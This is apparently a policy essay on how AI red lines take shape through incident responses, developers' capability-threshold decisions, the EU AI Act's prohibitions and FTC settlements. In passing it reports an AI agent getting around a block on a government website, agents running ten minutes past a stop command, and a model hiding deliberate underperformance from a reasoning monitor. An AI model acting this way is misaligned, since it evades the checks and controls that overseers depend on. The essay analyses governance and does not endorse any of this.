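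One government's description of an incident cannot create customary law, which requires general practice. The greater risk is a de facto precedent. For example, an official running the planned US–China channel for AI incidents might have to decide whether an intrusion deserves an alert. If Australia had called a break-in to a national health agency's server minor, the official could easily decide that the new intrusion can wait until morning. After several such decisions, a high threshold for alerts would exist in practice, though neither government had chosen it.

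### One vivid case

An early incident can also distort a definition by making its own features seem essential. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that people who make a rule while deciding a real case tend to assume the case is typical of those the rule will govern. In space law, for example, Cosmos 954 was radioactive, and the 1992 principles that followed dealt with nuclear power sources. Ordinary debris is far more common, but the UN did not endorse general guidelines for limiting it until 2007, and those are voluntary.

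In the Medicare breach, an agent got around a block on a government website, and a company took months to report it. Lawmakers with that case in mind will probably write rules about unauthorised access and prompt notification. Both are useful, but neither would cover the agent in the ten-minute overrun, or one that hands its task to another company's agent before stopping. These agents may never enter a computer without permission. Although no prime minister has had to hold a press conference about such an agent, they are closer to what people fear when they talk about losing control of AI.

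A severe first incident can also set the red line too high. If the first incident to draw a wide reaction kills hundreds of people, governments may define the line by that death toll, and every near miss before or after it will seem to be permitted.

### Reserving a position

One reply is that an official who calls a breach "minor" the next morning does little legal harm, because states can protect themselves. A government can say that it accepts a payment or an apology without giving up any legal claim, or that it has not yet decided whether an act was lawful. If it objects clearly and persistently to a customary rule while the rule is forming, the International Law Commission accepts that the rule will not bind it. A state that did not know about an incident was in no position to react, so its silence does not count against it.

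The reply is sound on legal obligation but hard for governments to act on, because they must notice that an incident matters for the law while they are still finding out what happened. In the Medicare case, the notification took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and PM&C found that uncertainty about whether the incident was novel had stopped agencies from considering its wider implications early. Smaller states with few international lawyers would find this even harder.

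Declaring that a case sets no precedent also does not stop others from citing it as one. When Kosovo declared independence in 2008, the United States recognised it but insisted that it was a special case and set no precedent. Six years later, Crimea's parliament cited Kosovo in its own declaration of independence, days before Russia annexed the territory.

Even so, reserving a position carries little diplomatic risk, and governments could prepare the wording before the next incident. Australia could have said in September that its assessment of the harm had no bearing on whether the intrusion was lawful, and that it reserved its position under international law. That statement would not have accused the United States of anything, and it would have made "relatively minor" much harder to quote as a legal view. A government that wants a red line to develop would have to go further and say what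 it thinks the rule is, for instance that states must take reasonable care to prevent AI agents developed on their territory from entering other governments' systems without permission. Other governments could then support or reject that claim, which they could not do after NotPetya because its victims never made one.

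## Developers' first decisions that a model crossed a threshold

While governments were still working out what to say about incidents, AI developers had already begun to judge their own models against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards under a company's safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI each made their first such decision in 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at its highest level for the first time. These decisions don't bind anyone else, but regulators, judges and rival companies have few other worked examples of how to judge when a model is dangerous, so they may adopt the companies' interpretations.

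### How a company decides

Both companies' policies describe a dangerous ability in a sentence or two. Staff and outside testers test the model and compare its scores with cut-offs the company has chosen as warning signs. Experts then interpret the scores, since a model may have memorised the answers or refused questions it could have answered. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. The company applies the safeguards its policy requires for the threshold and publishes its findings, usually in a "system card".

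The sentence in the policy is a standard, while the cut-offs look like rules. The company can replace the cut-offs whenever it likes, and a good deal depends on them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for this, with cut-offs based on how human experts scored:

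| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model trained to refuse. This cautious choice raised the number of tests Astra passed from two to three. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of those three tests, because recent models may be too capable for them to be informative. It concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High.

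### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Every Anthropic model before May 2025 ran under the second level, ASL-2. A model crossed the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. On 22 May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

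Anthropic did not find that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It explained that its policy requires the higher standard both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) quotes the company as unable to "clearly rule out" the danger. Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The gap is worrying, though someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

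As a result of the decision, Anthropic added software that screens conversations as they happen and blocks dangerous ones, though it exempts some users. It also strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing these measures before it had a model that needed them, which must have made the cautious decision easier.

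### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software for its users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the company's first product with a High biological rating. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

The month before, OpenAI had described its o3 model as below the High threshold, according to BGR. The agent did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous ability. The rating changed anyway, perhaps because the agent had new tools or because the safeguards were ready.

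OpenAI soon treated the decision as a precedent. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the reasoning version High "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeated the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word. More than a year later, it gave Astra the same rating, still as a precaution, and again noted that laboratory studies might change its assessment.

Both companies chose safeguards when they were unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy required this, much as the Beijing statement would place the burden of proof on developers. OpenAI presented caution as its own choice, which leaves it freer to choose differently next time. A regulator could learn from these decisions how the two companies handled uncertainty, but not what a model must be able to do before it counts as dangerous.

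### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model has "Critical" cybersecurity capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, "without human intervention", find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

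OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra "meets" the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

OpenAI had promised to halt at this level until it had adequate safeguards, and the Global Call's organisers count that promise as a working red line. Because of the promise, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored all of the model's tool use, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers. But it released Astra 27 days after the first public doubt. "Critical" worked as a condition for release, and OpenAI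 itself decided when it had met that condition.

That second decision also required judgment, because the framework's standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards back up the refusals. Still, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that Astra is better than Sol at hiding its reasoning. When researchers told Astra to do badly on one test and avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. This weakens any claim that a low score shows a model lacks an ability.

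OpenAI's next model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, also received a Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released the model in November with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. By then OpenAI had an established way of handling Critical models.

### What counts as hardened

Unlike the earlier ratings, the finding that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold helps define the threshold's terms, because someone had to decide what "many", "hardened" and "without human intervention" require. OpenAI's summary of the finding is a little looser than the threshold's text, saying that Astra could exploit flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

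The difference matters in one of its tests. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without giving it any technical ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. A strict reader could call that request human intervention, but Astra passes easily on OpenAI's summary because nobody guided each step. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

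The outside evidence was mixed when OpenAI made its decision. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest group. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a *fully* hardened target.

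Stronger support came on 1 December from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest network so far, which the designers deliberately built with no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that finished. Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported the Critical rating, particularly on the second condition.

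Thesis9 lists three limits of the test: AISI ran it with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI still calls the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

The rating looks right to me only under OpenAI's framework, because meeting one condition is enough and a government body has now backed it.

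The meaning of "hardened" is less settled. Irregular's toughest targets withstood Astra, while AISI's network followed good defensive practice and was breached every time. If a developer's next model can breach a network like AISI's but not targets like Irregular's toughest, the developer could cite a respectable source for either rating.

### From company practice to law

A developer's decision can most easily become a precedent when others copy it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, recommended that other developers follow OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent. NTI's *Risky Business* singled out the decision to apply the High rating without definitive evidence. In August 2025 Google DeepMind also took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached its early-warning level for help with such weapons. The companies may have copied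 one another, or their models may have reached similar abilities in the same few months.

Governments are also asking companies what good practice looks like. An October 2026 post by the AI Security Institute sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent and how it will develop them with industry. OpenAI wants some of its practices to become compulsory. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and offers the company's own guidelines as a start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to establish "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen them later. When only a few companies have such safeguards, the consensus will probably resemble what those companies already do.

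The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers a more formal route. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act, and it lets them compare a new model with a "safe reference model". One way for a model to qualify as a reference is for its developer to complete a full risk assessment, judge the risks acceptable and send a report to the EU's AI Office. If a later model scores no higher on the relevant tests and brings no materially different danger, it counts as "similarly safe or safer", and the developer can skip some duties, including independent outside evaluation of that risk.

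A company's own judgment that a risk was acceptable can therefore reduce its legal obligations for later models. A model that scores higher than the reference model doesn't qualify for this reduction. So the Code mostly turns decisions that a model was safe enough into precedents, and it offers little help with the more capable models that red lines are meant to stop.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow what they have published. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) applies relevant parts of the company's Preparedness Framework to the California law and the EU Code.

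SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promise a legal duty. If OpenAI's published framework required certain safeguards for a Critical model and the company ignored them, California could sue. But the law lets each company set its own thresholds. A rival could publish a cyber threshold far above Astra's abilities and still comply.

### Two tugs without radios

Courts could spread one company's practice to others through the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. American courts treat industry custom as evidence of what is reasonable, so following common practice strengthens a company's defence. A company that falls short of it would have to explain why.

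Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers could point out that OpenAI monitored and restricted a model with similar abilities, and ask why this developer did not. The developer would reply that one company's policy is not an industry custom. It could add that judges should not turn voluntary caution into a legal minimum, because companies would then have a reason to promise less.

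The classic case on the limits of custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by the federal appeals judge Learned Hand. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. The tugs' owner could fairly say that most tugs carried no radio, since only one line routinely supplied them, but Hand still held the owner liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually good evidence of prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and courts must in the end decide what care is required.

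Under his reasoning, a court could find it careless to let agents keep running for ten minutes after a stop command, even if every operator tolerated it. A plaintiff also need not prove that most developers use a safeguard, since one company's use may show that it was available and affordable. A first determination can therefore raise the standard of care more easily than it can cap it. However, these lawsuits take years, and a court rules only after someone has suffered harm.

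### Companies keep rewriting the thresholds

All these routes assume that the companies' definitions remain unchanged long enough for others to adopt them, and so far they have not. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that it also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned that the published list of changes was incomplete. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, preferred the framework's new structure but thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because it did not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

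Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to hold back models when it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

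A company can also move a threshold without changing its wording. For Astra, OpenAI retired the tests it had used to assess High cyber capability, which had become too easy for models. It also replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capability. It set most of the new cut-offs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that setting them was difficult. These changes were probably improvements, since a variable name in one of the old tests had given a clue to the answers. But they mean that a model could need more or less capability to reach "Critical" in 2027 than in 2026, even if the wording is identical.

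This record is strong evidence against the idea that early decisions automatically become fixed definitions. SB 53 would not prevent the rewriting, because a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Courts also have trouble identifying an industry custom when the industry's practices change every year.

Developers' decisions about thresholds have lasted better than their written policies. OpenAI has kept its High biological safeguards since ChatGPT agent, even though it has never claimed definitive proof that it needs them. No OpenAI model had received a High rating for persuasion when the company dropped that category, so it had few safeguards to remove. Two examples are thin evidence, but they suggest that the response to a threshold, such as restricted access and constant monitoring, becomes fixed first. The most consequential habit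 may be releasing Critical models once developers judge the safeguards good enough. A government that wanted to forbid such models outright in 2028 would have to argue against several years of releases.

### Judging one's own model

A developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests, grades the results and sells the model. Each week of delay costs it money and may let a competitor get ahead, so it has a reason to find that a model falls just short of the threshold, or that the safeguards are just sufficient. It can also have a reason to overstate a model's cyber abilities, since a frightening rating is good advertising to customers who buy security tools.

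The companies' best reply is that they know their models better than anyone else. They have versions of the model without safeguards, records of its training and staff who have worked with it for months. For example, OpenAI noticed that Astra's perfect score on one public hacking test was partly suspect because, when the model could not exploit the flaw in the task, it had recalled a different known flaw. An outsider with only the score might have missed this. Outsiders also depend on what the developer gives them. When AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra, it had limited time, and up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in long simulated attacks.

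OpenAI's conduct in August is also hard to explain by self-interest alone, since it announced a problem that nobody outside the company had found and delayed a valuable product. Even so, developers' knowing more is a reason to make them hand over their evidence, but it doesn't give them a better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. Türk raised this objection to leaving the choice to any single company.

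Outside review would make the first decisions less self-serving. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, with procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The four organizations will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They could usefully also review the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold, with a right to publish a dissent. Some lawmakers would go further and require government approval before release.

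Publishing the reasons for a decision helps regulators judge how far to follow it. For example, OpenAI disclosed Irregular's failed attacks on fully hardened targets, so a regulator can see that the evidence for Astra's rating was uneven. Publication may discourage careless copying, but it may also encourage careful copying, because a well-argued decision is easier to cite.

Lawmakers could also provide, by treaty or statute, that a developer's decision under its own policy sets no precedent for what a red line means, while leaving regulators free to use the underlying test results. This clause would stop a company from arguing that a regulator must accept its reading of "hardened". It would do less to keep an official from relying on OpenAI's system card when it is the only guidance available and a model must be assessed within days. The clause would work better if the regulator also had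 to publish its own definition and tests before the next model arrives.

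## Guidelines and enforcement under domestic AI prohibitions

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists prohibited AI practices and is the main example of AI red lines in binding law. EU regulators publish their interpretation of these prohibitions and can punish companies that break them. The United States has no comparable federal list, but one of its regulators has built up detailed privacy duties by settling cases one at a time.

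### Ten prohibitions and their limits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act began with eight prohibitions, and two more took effect on 2 December 2026. Most forbid companies to sell a particular kind of AI system in the EU, put it into service or use it.

| Forbidden practice | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Must distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
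| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Same |
| Social scoring | Must lead to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Must rely solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping facial images to build recognition databases | Must be untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses allowed |
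| Inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired data allowed |
| Identifying people remotely in real time in public places for law enforcement | Allowed where strictly necessary for narrowly defined purposes |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent (new) | Makers of general image tools must have adequate safeguards |
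| Making child sexual abuse material (new) | Same, with defences under national law, for example for police work |

These red lines are absolute only within the limits that legislators set for each prohibition. None of them covers an agent that ignores a stop command. The Act instead addresses loss of control by placing duties on the makers of the most advanced models.

The eight original prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller businesses face the lower of the two. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says authorities could impose fines from 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026. The dates differ because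 the Act's chapter on penalties took effect a year before the chapter that gives supervisors most of their powers. Supervisors therefore lacked most of their powers for the first 18 months of the prohibitions.

### A welfare agency looks for fraud

UNESCO's members backed a prohibition on social scoring in 2021 but left the term largely undefined. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, *Prohibited AI Practices*, is much more specific. It bans social scoring only when three conditions are all met. The system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The resulting score must lead to worse treatment for them. That treatment must also either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

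The Commission, the EU's executive body, then published guidelines with examples. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives one of prohibited social scoring, in which a welfare agency uses AI to estimate how likely families are to claim household allowances fraudulently, based on irrelevant data such as ethnic origin or skin colour. The Future of Privacy Forum lists credit checks, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection as outside the prohibition, provided that they serve a legitimate purpose with relevant data and proportionate safeguards.

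Fraud detection therefore appears among both the permitted and the forbidden examples, and the main difference is whether the data is relevant. The forbidden example is easy to judge, since discrimination law would probably condemn an agency that scored families by skin colour anyway. A harder case would be an agency that scored families by how often they had moved house and whether they had paid their rent late. Frequent moves might indicate a false address, or only poverty. Late rent has some connection with household money, but landlords collected that data for another reason. A careful lawyer could use the guidelines to argue either that this scoring is permitted or that it is forbidden.

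No regulator or court appears to have ruled on such a case under Article 5. The nearest guidance from the EU Court of Justice is a December 2023 judgment under data protection law. The court held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. The judgment suggests that a company cannot escape responsibility just because someone else acts on its score, but it does not explain when two social contexts are "unrelated".

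### Guidance that arrived two days late

The Act required the Commission to write the guidelines, and the Commission approved the content of a draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the guidelines would apply on formal adoption, once translations were ready. They have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July 2025.

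The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A dispute can reach it in two main ways. If a national authority fines a company, the company can challenge the fine in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice what Article 5 means and must follow the answer. If the fine comes from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest AI providers, the Court can cancel, reduce or increase it. Either way, the judgment is likely to come years after the conduct.

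The guidelines are not binding, but the Act requires member states to take them into account when setting their rules on penalties. A company that copied a practice the guidelines list as permitted would therefore have a good argument against a heavy fine. It could still be fined, however, and the Court could decide that the guidelines were wrong to permit the practice.

Summaries of guidance can also misstate the law. The Bundesnetzagentur's page lists the same conditions for the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities as for the ban on manipulation, including the use of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The statute does not require such techniques for the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. A toy company that relied on the page might conclude that it could exploit children's trust as long as it did so openly. A court would follow the statute, but a child might already have hurt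 herself by then.

### Many incidents, no decisions

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal investigation under Article 5. Full enforcement had begun only four months earlier, and member states were still choosing their authorities in May.

There were many possible cases. For its first annual review of the prohibitions, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. About 30% deserved closer analysis, and roughly two thirds of those, or some 750 incidents in 17 months, either fell under Article 5 or were similar enough to assess against it. The number is a rough guide at best, because the database relies mostly on brief summaries of media reports from around the world, and the Commission often lacked the details to classify the incidents.

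The review also shows that the Commission expects enforcement to settle how much financial harm is enough for a prohibition to apply. AI systems that help criminals run scams may fall under the first two prohibitions, but only if they cause "significant" financial harm. The Commission did not propose a figure and said it would watch how member states interpret the requirement. Companies therefore do not know whether the loss is measured per victim or in total, which matters if a fraudster takes €200 from each of 10,000 pensioners and steals €2 million overall.

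Three kinds of authority will decide cases under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities handle most others, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles those used by EU institutions. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that researchers are concerned enforcement may be uneven.

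### How the list gained two entries

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs, and it often complied. The Commission had no AI Act prohibition to apply. It concluded in its review that the ban on manipulation did not cover such images, because the systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour, and that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities did not cover them either. In January 2026 it instead opened a formal investigation into X under an older law on online platforms.

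EU legislators then changed Article 5 quickly by adding the two new prohibitions to a pending bill to simplify the AI Act. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) dates their provisional deal to 7 May, Parliament's endorsement to 16 June and final adoption by governments to 29 June. The prohibitions applied from 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal. By comparison, the Novichok entries in the chemical weapons schedules took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning.

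The legislators were lucky to have a suitable bill, because Article 5 can be changed only through full legislation, whereas the Commission can add high-risk uses to another list in the Act by itself. The bill also had to pass before 2 August, when the rules it postponed would otherwise have started. Finland warned in comments to the Council of the European Union that new prohibitions could delay the bill, while Ireland supported including them.

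The Grok scandal probably explains the speed of the change, but the problem was older. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, names no incident and refers to the "widespread use" of such systems. The Commission's review identified the gap from incidents recorded before June 2025. Yet when the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to amend the list. The review, which is the scheduled procedure for finding missing red lines, came out on 20 May 2026, 13 days after legislators had agreed to fill the gap.

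### A ban with a duty of care inside it

The new wording is long and careful, but applying it still requires judgment. A company may not sell a system intended to make the forbidden images. It also may not sell a general system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban applies to users only if they set out to make the images.

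Suppose an image generator blocks 99.9% of a million attempts to undress real people, but still produces a thousand such images. The Regulation's introductory text, which helps interpret the law, says safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider might therefore comply, even though the red line was meant to prevent those thousand images. If competitors learn to block 99.99%, the same system could become illegal with no change in the law.

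This approach is sensible for general-purpose tools because no developer can guarantee perfect refusals. But it turns part of an absolute prohibition into a duty to take reasonable care, and it bases the standard partly on industry practice. Someone drafting a ban on agents that escape human control would face the same choice between forbidding every failure, which might ban all capable agents, and requiring adequate safeguards, which would tolerate some escapes.

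The legislators put many of their examples in the introductory text, which excludes cartoonish bodies, medical simulations and changes to the background of an existing intimate picture. Those examples matter because the February 2025 guidelines do not cover the new prohibitions, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out.

### Privacy duties made by settlement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, started from a much shorter text. Its main statute forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and does not mention privacy. From the late 1990s the FTC applied those words to companies' handling of personal data. It would investigate a company and draft a complaint, and the company would usually accept an order without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC published both the complaint and the order.

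The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these settlements work much like judge-made law. Hardly any of the cases had produced a court judgment, but privacy lawyers read each new complaint for the facts that had troubled the FTC, compared it with earlier ones and advised clients accordingly. The FTC generally built on its previous positions. It began by holding companies to the promises in their privacy policies and gradually developed minimum standards, such as reasonable data security, that applied regardless of what a company had promised.

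The FTC has extended this method to facial recognition. In December 2023 it announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used the technology in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. Errors were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent this harm, such as testing the system's accuracy.

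Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. One commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, told other companies to treat the order as a baseline for their own programmes.

Article 5 would probably not have forbidden what Rite Aid did, because its ban on live facial recognition covers law enforcement and not shops acting for themselves (EU data protection law might have stopped it). The FTC's broad "unfair or deceptive" standard therefore covered a harmful use that Article 5's detailed list leaves out. But the FTC published a general policy on biometric technology only in May 2023, nearly three years after Rite Aid had stopped. The settlement imposed no fine, which made the late guidance less unfair to the company. In general the FTC cannot fine a company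 for a first breach of the standard, though it can seek penalties if the company later violates the order.

### The weakness of negotiated law

A settlement shows what a company was willing to accept, which may differ from what the law requires. Fighting a federal agency is expensive and embarrassing, so a company may agree to a doubtful interpretation of the law if the terms are tolerable. No judge tests the facts, and the agency writes the only full account of them. The law professor Justin Hurwitz made this point in the title of a 2016 article, *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*.

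Courts have partly agreed with the critics. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham for poor data security, but it agreed with the company that earlier consent orders were "of little use" for working out what the statute required. Three years later, another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded "reasonable" security without saying what the company had to do. Congress had doubts too. It let the FTC seek fines from a company that knowingly copies conduct the agency has already condemned in an order against someone else, but not if that order came from a settlement.

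Solove and Hartzog argue convincingly that lawyers treat FTC settlements as de facto precedents. Companies follow the settlements because they are the best available guide to what the agency will do next, so the settlements carry this weight only as long as the agency's views stay the same.

In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's AI writing tool could generate detailed fake reviews, and that December it finalised an order barring the company from offering a review-writing service. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025 under the new administration. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, citing the White House's plan to remove burdens on AI, although the statute had not changed. A developer that had removed a similar feature to comply with the FTC's first reading of the statute would have given up revenue for a duty that lasted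 a year.

The AI Office could develop the same habit, because it can close an investigation by making a company's promises legally binding. The 2026 Regulation requires it to publish such decisions, including the company's name and the main content. This helps other companies, but no judge would have reviewed the agreement they were reading.

Texas has a list closer to Article 5. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids government bodies from social scoring and forbids anyone from developing AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, among other things. The state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. No enforcement action under the law appears to be public so far. The grace period is fair to first offenders, but if a company fixes its system in time, there is no court ruling to guide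 others.

### Powers that treaty bodies lack

The Commission's guidelines gave companies dozens of worked examples when no authority had decided a case. A regulator could do the same for stop commands within months by listing which overruns it would treat as ordinary faults and which as loss of control. But guidelines can only clarify existing prohibitions. The manipulation ban would not cover the Grok images however fully the Commission explained it, and only legislators could add a ban that did.

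Examples also don't settle cases that fall between them, such as the family that paid its rent late. In the EU, such a dispute can go to the Court of Justice, whose interpretation every national judge must follow. A treaty committee usually cannot issue rulings that bind national judges.

The larger difference is access to evidence, such as the logs in the ten-minute overrun. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also inspect premises and fine companies that refuse to cooperate up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. National authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The International Court of Justice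 and the Human Rights Committee have no comparable powers.

Few countries have given their regulators such powers over AI models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. They found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so authorities mostly have to wait for harm before they can act. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

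An AI treaty could gain these powers by requiring each party to create them in domestic law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to criminalize what it prohibits. The treaty's own body would interpret the red line, and national regulators would collect the evidence and impose the penalties. This would work only if the countries with the leading developers took part. The EU can pressure an American company because the company wants to sell in Europe. It has much less power over a model that the company uses only in its own laboratories, like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

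## Rulings given before a developer acts

A regulator can apply a prohibition to real facts before any breach by giving an advance ruling. A company describes something it plans to do, and the regulator answers whether the law forbids it. If the regulator says the plan is legal, it cannot punish the company later, provided the company told the truth and kept to its plan. The ruling concerns one applicant's plan, unlike a court's advisory opinion. The company can usually go ahead without asking, at its own risk, whereas under pre-clearance even a harmless act is illegal until the regulator approves it.

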